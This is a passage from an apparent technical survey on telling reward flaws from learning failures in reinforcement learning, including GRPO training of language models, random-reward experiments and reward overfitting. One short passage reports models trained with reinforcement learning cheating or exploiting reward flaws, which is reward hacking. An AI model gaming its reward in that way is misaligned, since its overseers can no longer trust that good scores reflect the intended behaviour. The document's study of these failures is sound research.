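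Jin and colleagues show learning curves for three DoorKey designs, and the same question arises for one of them. The percentages are the share of training episodes that ended at the exit, averaged over five seeds.

| Design | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| C1, with PPO | 79.9% at 75,000 steps | 5.2% at 300,000 steps |
| C2, with PPO | Near 60% | Near 60%, with large differences between seeds |
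| C3, with A2C | 8.0% in the first 25,000 steps | 99.5% at 150,000 steps |

Someone who picked the leading design at 75,000 steps would have chosen C1 and discarded C3, which FARL finally selected. C1's collapse could be a learning failure, or the agent could have found something that earned more reward than leaving. A plot of C1's return would help distinguish these explanations.

Jin and colleagues also ran a version of FARL that could change the observations and reward but had to use PPO with fixed settings. Its best DoorKey design never reached the exit. Its best design for Ant, a four-legged robot, moved slightly backwards, while the full system's best Ant design covered 273 metres. These failures might mean that no reward can make up for the wrong learner, or the restricted search may have stopped too soon, since it used 57 million training steps on Ant and the full search used about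 1.8 billion.

### Checking that the declared update ran

All these comparisons assume that the learner does what its description says. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, found a case where it didn't. They examined earlier experiments in which a Qwen language model learned to play Connect Four from a teacher's recorded moves. According to the experiment's summary, the loss for each move was

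−w × log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the model gives to the move and w is the game's return after subtracting an average. After a worse-than-average game, w is negative, so training should make the teacher's moves less likely.

The logged values didn't match this. Dividing the loss by −log π(a) recovers the weight that the program used. In one batch of moves, every game had the same outcome and w should have been −1.70, but the logged ratio was 0.25. All 1,400 ratios from one group of runs lay between 0.25 and 1.25. Each ratio is an average over a batch, so it doesn't give the weight of every move, but the ratios indicate that the model was learning to copy the teacher after bad games too, only less strongly than after good ones. As long as the weights stayed positive, no change to the reward would have made the model avoid the losing moves.

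The added rewards in these experiments were also not always applied. They came from a stored table of another language model's judgements, and positions missing from the table got no added reward. In the first set of runs, the program found an entry for only 34% of lookups with a conventional policy and 43% with Qwen, so those runs were a poor test of the added reward.

In a separate experiment, Luan and colleagues show a simple way to check whether a reward term reaches the learner. They kept the reward for winning and losing, and added a rule-based reward for individual moves, once with its normal sign and once reversed. Over three seeds, agents won 57.2% of games without the extra reward, 46.7% with it and 2.8% with it reversed. The drop to 2.8% shows that the reversed reward was reaching the learner. The normal version still didn't help, so a change in behaviour is not evidence that a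 reward is good. If reversing the term had changed nothing, the designer should have looked for a bug before rewriting the term.

Luan and colleagues also traced a lost game to the code connecting the policy to the game. After the model proposed a full column three times, the code played a different column and missed an immediate win. Watching the game would not have shown that the code, rather than the model, chose that move.

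### Learners that need less tuning

Much of this evidence comes from algorithms published between 2015 and 2017, and newer designs aim to work without retuning. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks. SimbaV2, a network architecture from 2025, keeps the weights and internal signals at a constant size and rescales rewards to make their magnitude matter less. It also uses one set of hyperparameters across many control tasks. With such a learner, a poor result on a new reward is somewhat less likely to come from poorly chosen hyperparameters.

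One way to measure the need for tuning is to compare the average score when each task uses its own best setting with the average score when all tasks use the best single setting. For example, Henderson and colleagues tested PPO with three activation functions, which determine how each unit in the policy network responds to its input.

| Activation function | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
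| tanh | 2,790 | 2,201 | 2,496 |
| ReLU | 2,695 | 2,971 | 2,833 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2,587 | 2,895 | 2,741 |

Choosing the best activation function for each task gives an average of 2,881, only 48 points more than using ReLU for both. Scores from more varied tasks would need a common scale before averaging.

The measure is zero for the network sizes in the same study because layers of 64 units were best on both tasks. Yet the largest network scored 61 on one task and −1,180 on the other. A low value means only that one good setting exists. To judge whether most settings are good, the designer also needs the spread of results over settings chosen in advance.

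Results from 2026 suggest that the spread can still be large. Jin and colleagues used SAC, the algorithm SimbaV2 builds on, to train a simulated hand to pick up an object and carry it to a target. Each of these rounds used the same reward, observations and network, and ran for 5 million training steps.

| Round | Learning rate | Discount factor | Target update rate | Steps before learning starts | Success with each seed |
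|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.00012 | 0.988 | 0.0037 | 200,000 | 98%, 0%, 25% |
| 12 | 0.00020 | 0.983 | 0.0055 | 1 million | 1%, 97%, 75% |
| 13 | 0.00012 | 0.987 | 0.0098 | 1 million | 99%, 99%, 94% |

SAC keeps a second copy of its value network that changes more slowly, and the target update rate sets how quickly the copy follows the original. The average success rate rose from 41% to 58% and then to 97%. Rounds 11 and 13 had nearly the same learning rate and discount factor, so the improvement between them probably came from the target update rate, the later start or chance variation among the three seeds. Round 14 used a learning rate about four times higher, along with several other changes, and all three runs failed completely.

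One seed had already reached 98% in round 11, so this learner could master the task with this reward. The average of 41% had still looked like a reason to rewrite the reward.

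## The same diagnosis in reinforcement learning of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the model how likely each token is to come next, and reinforcement learning then adjusts those probabilities. The model is the policy, the question and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer and usually gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common RLVR algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write several answers to the same question. It then makes the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the tokens in those that scored below it less likely.

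### A policy that starts with habits

A simulated robot usually starts by moving at random, so it learned whatever it can do during training. A pretrained language model can already solve many problems before reinforcement learning begins, and the number depends on how the problems are presented. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The model solved 50.6% of them when each question came in Qwen's own template, which is fixed text placed around the question. With no training between tests, it solved 69.0% without a template and none with the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model.

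Liu and colleagues also looked at DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that reinforcement learning turned into R1-Zero. Even before that training, it wrote "Aha" and "wait" while checking its work, a habit that many people had credited to the reinforcement learning.

The best policy for a language model can't be computed by value iteration, as it can for a grid, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different answers of 1,000 tokens. But the highest possible reward is often known, because a right answer earns 1. A designer can therefore write a correct solution and see whether the checker gives it a 1. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek, where 17.500 means 17,500. One of their scoring programs had rejected five of six correct answers written this way.

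The starting model's success over several attempts at a question is a more useful reference than a human's solution, which doesn't show that the model could have learned to solve it. Liu and colleagues measured how often at least one of eight attempts was right, since GRPO needs some right answers to reinforce. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 85% of groups. Every answer in those groups then gets the same reward as the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

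Repeating a run can also take a lot of compute. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), one run with a 32-billion-parameter model took 256 H100 processors about 44 hours, or about 11,300 processor-hours. Ten seeds would take about 113,000. Many designers therefore train once, see the score go up, and conclude that the reward worked.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

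Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this conclusion is unsafe. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards, some deliberately useless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
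| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Under the coin toss, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so a learning failure is impossible. The reward is badly flawed, because a model that never solves a problem scores the same on average as one that always does. Yet training on it produced almost three quarters of the gain from the correct reward. The reward for incorrect answers produced an even larger gain, although the policy that maximizes it gives wrong answers.

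Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, also gained from most of the rewards. But OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only from the correct reward, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, only from rewards that carried some information about the right answer. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen models could have reported a gain that would not carry over to OLMo or Llama.

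Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to Qwen2.5-Math's habit, acquired in pretraining, of reasoning by writing out computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter article by one of the researchers, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to more than 90% under the useless rewards, and accuracy rose with it. On this account, the training made the model use a good method more often but taught it no new mathematics.

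The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes random rewards' ability to strengthen a model's habits to the clipping limit of about 20%, which GRPO shares with PPO. Above that limit, better-than-average rewards can't raise a token's probability, but below-average rewards can still lower it. A token with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%, while one at 90% never reaches it because its limit would be 108%. A similar floor limits how far a probability can fall. Random rewards otherwise raise probabilities as often as they lower them, so clipping leaves a small bias towards whatever the model was already likely to write.

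*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that already accurate models gain because they write fewer wrong answers that could be randomly rewarded.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to leaked test questions. If Qwen's pretraining data contained the MATH-500 problems, even useless training might help the model recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for signs of such recall inside the model. It assumes that the questions the model went from getting wrong to getting right during training were leaked, so they are weak evidence of leakage.

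A simpler possibility is that the training mostly made up for a poor prompt. Training with the coin-toss reward raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same model without training, by leaving out the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training. With such a prompt, this untrained model scored 61.6%. The two studies may have scored answers differently, so a difference of a point or two means little. Training with the correct reward raised the score to 78.5%, which is 29.1 points above the original score but only 9.5 above the best untrained score.

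### Two checkpoints, the same random rewards

These explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary run because the model generates its own training data. A better model generates better answers, so the coin toss rewards different text. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed this difference. They took two checkpoints (saved copies) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

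They ran the experiment as follows:

1. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and Mao and colleagues stored both sets.
2. They assigned random rewards to the stored answers.
3. They trained both checkpoints on each set, so that the two learners received exactly the same answers with exactly the same rewards.
4. They repeated this 16 times, for 500 updates each time, and tested every trained model on new problems.

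| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The problems were synthetic, so the model probably wasn't recalling leaked answers, although the extra pretraining may have included many problems of the same kind.

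The runs were more uneven than the averages suggest. In the second row, the best of the 16 runs accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained in total, and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. So with answers from the earlier checkpoint, most of the difference between the two learners comes from one run. The last row is better evidence of a difference between them. Without its best run, the later checkpoint still gained 11.7 points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.3 from the same answers.

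Someone who had trained only once and happened to get the run that reached 80% could reasonably have concluded that the reward was good, even though it was assigned by coin toss. A rise in the task metric, however large, therefore doesn't show that the reward was informative.

Mao and colleagues found that training could improve accuracy even when the questions were meaningless. They replaced the text of each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. Training a still later checkpoint this way with random rewards raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted a way of working that the model already had, and random updates sometimes strengthened it.

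A lack of improvement is just as ambiguous. Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic before training. With a reward for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A designer who saw only the first result might have rewritten the reward, even though the same reward worked for the other checkpoint.

### A random-reward control

One precaution is to train another model with random rewards and everything else unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this with a Greek-language version of Qwen3.6. Before training, they wrote down that they would withdraw any result that the random-reward run matched.

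They wanted to correct two errors in their model's output. Before training, it left out the requested final answer line on 24.1% of questions and put the answer in the wrong part of its output on 3.5%. Training with a reward for correct, properly formatted and finished answers reduced these rates to 2.5% and 0%. With random rewards, the rates barely changed, at 22.1% and 3.6%. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, and comparing the rates before and after training could not have shown this without the random-reward control.

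Each reward was run with only one seed. If random rewards produce a large jump in one run out of 16, as they may have done in the second row of Mao and colleagues' table, a single control run will usually miss it. The evidence here is stronger than one pair of runs, because two other models trained with the same formatting reward plus additional terms also omitted the answer line far less often, in 5.6% and 2.8% of cases. Since each run took only about 78 processor-hours, a few more random-reward seeds would be worth running.

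### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO can produce some of this growth by itself, although many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of R) / (standard deviation of R),

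where Rᵢ is its reward and R stands for all the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely. GRPO then divides by the length of the answer, |oᵢ|, so each token gets a push of Aᵢ / |oᵢ|.

Suppose half of the answers in a group are right. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every right answer has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one has an advantage of −1. Each token gets a push of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

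For example, suppose two wrong answers share their first 99 tokens. At the next token, one ends and the other continues for another 901 tokens. The choice to end gets a push of −0.01 and the choice to continue gets −0.001. The penalty for ending is ten times as large, so the model becomes more likely to continue. For right answers the signs are reversed, and the model learns to stop sooner.

Both wrong answers earned a reward of 0, and the reward has no term for length. A designer who saw rambling wrong answers might still suspect that the reward favoured long answers and add a length penalty. This would also penalise long right answers, including any that needed the length.

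Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving very hard and very easy questions more weight in training than their rewards alone would. In a group of eight answers, it doubles the updates when four are right and roughly triples them when one or seven are right.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They report that it stops wrong answers from growing longer and maintains the model's reasoning performance. They also examined several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this division. They guess that programmers copied it from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every text has the same length.

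The bias doesn't explain all growth in length, since some problems need long answers. A designer can test for it by training again with the same reward but without the division. A designer can also check without a new run, by plotting length over training separately for right and wrong answers to the same questions. If the wrong answers grow while the right ones stay short, the division is a likely cause, because a reward that favoured long answers should lengthen both.

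### How much the seed matters

Results from language models differ on how many seeds a designer needs. Zheng and colleagues trained models to write programs for coding contests, under rewards that tested the programs on inputs of different sizes. They ran three of these rewards with three seeds each. After 6,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% of problems under the loosest of the three rewards and 61.6% under the strictest, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.5 and 0.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

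The ways programs failed varied more across seeds. On hard problems, 49.0% of the 32-billion-parameter model's programs under the strictest reward crashed or gave a wrong result, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Three seeds were still enough to show a difference between the rewards. Under the looser reward, 17.3% of programs ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% under the strict one, with standard deviations of about 1 point. The looser reward did encourage slow programs, as expected from tests with small inputs, but this effect was not visible in the overall success rate.

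Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a much larger spread when they trained the same model on the same Greek text three times, changing only the seed. The model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples, so it doesn't directly show how much reinforcement learning varies.

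Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true value behind their measured standard deviation of 4.4 points could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The same calculation for a standard deviation of 0.5 in the coding study gives an upper limit of about 3.1, or about 1.1 if the study's three rewards have the same spread and can be pooled. The difference in spread between the two studies is therefore probably not due to the chance choice of seeds.

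The cause is unclear because they used different models, training methods and tests. The low-scoring Greek model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Failure to follow the format may therefore explain much of its deficit. Its reasoning was about as long as that of the other two.

Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 12 runs of each version if the standard deviation is 4.4, by the formula for comparing two groups of runs, but two or three are plenty if it is 0.5. A designer can't assume the smaller standard deviation just because the training is reinforcement learning, since the ten seeds without a penalty in *HACKTRACE* ranged from cheating to complete collapse. An average across seeds can also look steady for hundreds of steps before the model begins to exploit a flaw, as happened with the planted preferences in rubric-based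 training.

Evaluation also adds noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, warn that scores on mathematics benchmarks are sensitive to the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. Small benchmarks are affected most. AIME 2024, a popular one, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 43.3% that Liu and colleagues report for their best model is 13 right answers. If a model had a 43.3% chance of solving each question independently, its score would vary from one test to the next with a standard deviation of 9 points. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces this noise, and it takes far less computation than training again.

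### Looking outside the algorithm first

Many practitioners think most failures blamed on the algorithm come from the reward, the data, the evaluation or the configuration, so they would check those first. *What Broke & Why*, the book with the chapter on six non-algorithm failures, leans toward this view. Verma lists eight symptoms of a failing run and what to check first for each. For five of them, the first check concerns the reward, the difficulty of the task, the evaluation or the software that generates the answers. For example, if the reward stays at zero, he first checks the program that extracts the final answer from the text.

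Kirouane and Petrocheilos provide independent examples of problems that could look, on a learning curve, like an algorithm that doesn't work. Their untrained Qwen model scored 20.8% when they limited its answers to 1,536 tokens, because 670 of 1,000 answers never reached a conclusion. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2%. During reinforcement learning, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 90% of answers. Those answers got no credit for being correct, so the model learned only to finish and to follow the format. In a pilot run, one term of the reward was always zero because the program never passed it the instruction to check, and no error message appeared.

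Verma's own evidence comes from runs on one or a few processors, and he organised the book around the runs that failed and the changes that fixed them. This is valuable for someone with a similar budget, because published papers rarely describe failed runs. But a run's recovery after a change doesn't prove what was wrong with it, especially if it also trained for longer, as his search agent did when he raised its limit on turns. Verma acknowledges that a small budget affects which problems appear first.

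A collection of cases also can't establish that *most* failures have a certain cause. That would require listing every failure in some set of projects and confirming each cause by changing only that one thing. Verma's book contains plenty of cases where the fix changes the learning algorithm rather than the reward. When models' answers lost their variety, he used a different form of clipping. For models made of many specialised subnetworks, he recommends computing GRPO's probability ratios over whole answers instead of single tokens.

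Some of the disagreement is about words. The division by answer length is part of GRPO's published formula, but in PPO it is a discrepancy between the formula and the code, and in a library that let users turn it on or off, it would be a setting. People could therefore blame the same long wrong answers on the algorithm, the implementation or the configuration. All three belong to the learner, so in each case the diagnosis is a learning failure and the reward is not at fault.

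Practitioners are right to check the reward and the length limit before trying another seed, even if nobody has counted how often each cause is responsible. Scoring a few known correct answers, counting how many answers the length limit cuts off and checking that every term of the reward varies takes an afternoon, while training the 32-billion-parameter model with another seed takes 11,000 processor-hours.

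## How the ranking of reward functions changes with the learner

A designer who dislikes a trained policy often edits the reward, trains the same learner again and keeps whichever reward did better on the task metric. This finds a good reward for that learner, but one of the rejected rewards might have done better with another algorithm or learning rate.

### The definition of reward overfitting

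Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely and then do worse than a rival on new ones. In their version, the reward function replaces the model, and learning contexts, each consisting of a learner and the environment it trains in, replace the examples.

Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and D the wider range of contexts that matter. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

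- the average task metric over D₁ is higher with r₁ than with r₂, and
- the average task metric over D is lower with r₁ than with r₂.

A reward can be overfit without having a reward flaw. Its best policy may be exactly what the designer wants, but many learners may reach that policy too slowly. The definition sets no minimum size for either difference, so a reward that performs only slightly worse across D also counts as overfit. Whether a reward counts as overfit also depends on which contexts D contains and how much weight each one gets.

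### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues tested the idea on Hungry Thirsty, their version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. As before, the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random after it drinks. In this version, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent can't observe how much time is left. Food and water are in randomly chosen corners, between 5 and 16 steps apart on the 6×6 grid.

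The task metric is still the number of steps without hunger. Booth and colleagues write a reward as four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The task metric written as a reward is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. Since the reward does not depend on location, there are few ways to shape it.

### 5,196 rewards, then 107

In the larger experiment, Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, which gives 6,561 combinations. They removed reward functions that give at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for either state without hunger, because an agent can then do best by drinking forever. They report that 5,196 remained. They trained Q-learning agents on each one for 2,000 episodes, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25,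 and averaged ten runs per setting. A run's score was the number of steps without hunger over all of training, out of a possible 400,000.

The smaller experiment compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms: PPO, A2C and DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A deep learning agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, so repeating the larger experiment with all three would have taken one machine almost two years. Booth and colleagues instead used 107 reward functions that practitioners had written by hand in a separate study. The best policy under each was the right one when food and water were close together. Each setting again had ten runs, and each run lasted 5,000 episodes, for a maximum score of a million.

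They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. This takes every pair of rewards and checks whether two learners put the pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

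| Learners compared | Number of rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
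| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

If two rankings of 107 rewards were unrelated, their correlation would usually fall between about −0.13 and 0.13, so only the correlation between PPO and A2C is clearly above zero. Based on these figures, knowing which of two rewards worked better with DDQN would not help anyone choose between them for A2C.

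The difference between learners is most striking for the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN (about 46 steps without hunger per episode) and 107 with A2C (about one such step every 47 episodes).

An extreme result among many is usually partly luck, so Booth and colleagues trained both learners on this reward another 30 times. The midpoints of their reported ranges for the average score are about 138,900 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap shrank by almost half but was still large and statistically significant. They also repeated the most extreme Q-learning cases 1,000 times each, and every difference remained.

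### Two extreme cases with different causes

A low score in these experiments can come from a reward flaw or a learning failure, and the repeated Q-learning runs seem to include examples of both. The scores below are again the centres of the reported ranges.

| Reward | Discount factor 0.99 | Lower discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,100 | 9,900 (at 0.5) |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 12,600 | 94,300 (at 0.8) |

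The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] penalizes hunger twice as much when the agent isn't thirsty. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.10. If it drinks and then walks to food five steps away, it receives −0.1 six times, for a discounted total of −0.197. Receiving the highest reward of 1 at every step after that would add only 0.03 after discounting, bringing the return to about −0.17. Drinking is therefore a mistake under this reward, and an agent that stays thirsty has learned correctly. Its low score comes from a reward flaw that the lower discount factor created.

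The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is different because it is positive only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. Thirst comes at random, so the agent collects this reward most often by eating as often as possible. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is almost the same as the one the designer wants, so the low score points to a learning failure.

A likely cause is the agent's starting estimates. If they are zero, Q-learning has to lower the estimate for a state that yields −1 per step to about −100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only to −5 at 0.8. The 6×6 grid has 864 combinations of state and action, so 400,000 steps allow an average of about 463 updates of each. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a reward of −1 every time, 463 updates would lower an estimate to −21 at 0.99 and to −4.95 at 0.8. At 0.99, actions the agent had tried less often would still look much better than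 they were, and it would keep going back to them. Singh and colleagues suggested that slightly negative rewards help Q-learning by encouraging exploration, but here the same effect could have caused far too much exploration.

### How much the rankings can show

Booth and colleagues interpret the low correlations as evidence that overfitting is common, but several features of the experiment make the correlations lower than they would be for the choices designers face in practice.

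Many of the 5,196 rewards were probably flawed, and how two learners rank bad rewards against each other hardly matters to someone choosing among good ones. The filter removed only one obvious kind of flaw, and it may not have removed all of that kind. Applied as written, it would leave 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, so if the researchers tested 5,196 different ones, at least 1,200 of them favour drinking over eating.

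The 107 handwritten rewards had passed a better test, but only for layouts with food and water close together. The reward that did so well with DDQN, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], gives 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty. If every move succeeds, walking between food and water averages about 0.40 per step when they are 5 steps apart. When they are 16 steps apart, it averages about 0.13, because the agent usually gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back, while staying at the water averages at least 0.17. The reward is therefore sound in one layout and flawed in another, and some of the low-scoring agents may have learned the behavior it favors.

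Chance lowers the correlations too. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and even two sets of ten runs with the *same* learner would not produce identical rankings. If the τ between two such sets were 0.3, then 0.12 between different learners would be much less alarming than if it were 0.9. The existing runs could be used to estimate this baseline by splitting each reward's ten runs into two groups of five and comparing the two groups' rankings of the rewards.

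The score also combines the quality of the final policy with the speed of learning. Suppose two rewards both lead to a policy with 60 steps without hunger per episode, but one gets there after 200 episodes and the other after 1,500. If the agents score nothing before that, the scores are 108,000 and 30,000. Someone who can train for longer would have no reason to prefer the faster reward.

A low correlation over the whole list is only weak evidence that the top of the list changes. Booth and colleagues took the rewards that had ranked first at each discount factor and trained 1,000 more agents on each. A dash marks a combination they did not repeat.

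| Reward | Ranked first at | Score at 0.99 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 0.99 | 98,100 | 107,300 | 100,700 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 0.8 | 81,200 | 87,700 | – |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 0.5 | 60,100 | – | 98,700 |

They emphasize that each setting's top reward beat the other settings' top rewards in 16 of 18 comparisons. But both exceptions involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which clearly beat the top reward for a discount factor of 0.8 and at least matched the one for 0.5. A reward with the best ten-run average out of thousands was probably lucky in those runs. A designer who used [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] throughout would have done well at every discount factor.

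This reward is also almost the task metric. Multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 gives exactly these numbers, and since every episode lasts 200 steps, the change doesn't affect which policy is best.

### A case of overfitting that holds up

The learning-rate experiment gives better evidence. Booth and colleagues ran the reward function that had won at each learning rate another 1,000 times at both rates, and this time their ranking did reverse from one rate to the other.

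| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 53,800 | 75,900 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 87,400 | 76,700 | 82,000 |

If D consists of these two learning rates with equal weight, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] is formally overfit to a learning rate of 0.05, because it does better than the alternative at that rate but worse on average. If the designer expects to use 0.05 more than about 68% of the time, it has the higher average and is no longer overfit. Anyone who calls a reward overfit should therefore specify the distribution of learners.

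The comparison between algorithms shows the learner's influence even more clearly. Of the 107 rewards, [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best for both PPO and A2C. The reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is that reward multiplied by 10.5 and lowered by 0.5, so it has the same best policy. With it, A2C scored only about 60,000 and Q-learning about 300,000, a difference that a reward flaw can't explain.

So a reward whose best policy is the right one can work well with one learner and badly with another, and the better of two rewards can change with the learning rate. The experiments don't establish that rankings of *good* rewards are unrelated across learners, or how often the order reverses in larger tasks. Hungry Thirsty is one small grid, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. Language-model experiments suggest that the effect also occurs outside grids, since rewards assigned by coin toss raised a Qwen model's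 mathematics score by 21 points but did little for OLMo.

### The case for fitting the reward to the learner

Singh and colleagues would not see a good fit to one learner as a defect, because they judge a reward only by how well the agent trained on it does on the designer's measure. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, develops the idea for the design of artificial agents. In the notation used here, the problem is to find

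R⋆ = arg max E[ M(h) ], over all rewards R in C,

where C is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, h is everything that happens when learner L trains and acts with reward R, and M(h) is the designer's measure. "Arg max" means the reward that gives the highest value.

If C includes the designer's own measure written as a reward, R⋆ can't do worse than that measure, because the designer could always have picked it. R⋆ can do better if the learner is limited. In Sorg's chess example, the designer only wants to win, but wins are too rare to guide a weak player, so a reward for capturing the opponent's queen can work better.

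Singh and colleagues give a more extreme case in a second grid, where food is inside two boxes. The agent has to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so a reward for eating gives it nothing to learn from during that time. The best of about 54,000 rewards made a half-open box less unpleasant than a closed one, so the agents practised opening boxes and could eat as soon as the food appeared.

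Singh and colleagues define an optimal reward by averaging over environments while keeping the agent fixed. Booth and colleagues use nearly the same formula but average over a range of learning contexts. They therefore disagree mostly about how the designer will later use the reward.

If a designer has one learner, trains it for a fixed time and uses only the resulting policy, fitting the reward to that learner is a sensible way to get a good policy. How the reward would work elsewhere doesn't matter. The designer can also tune the learner to suit the reward, as Singh and colleagues did by scoring each reward with the best of several learning rates and amounts of exploration. In the learning-rate table above, a designer who can also choose the rate would use the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] with a rate of 0.05, and that reward's poor result at 0.25 wouldn't matter.

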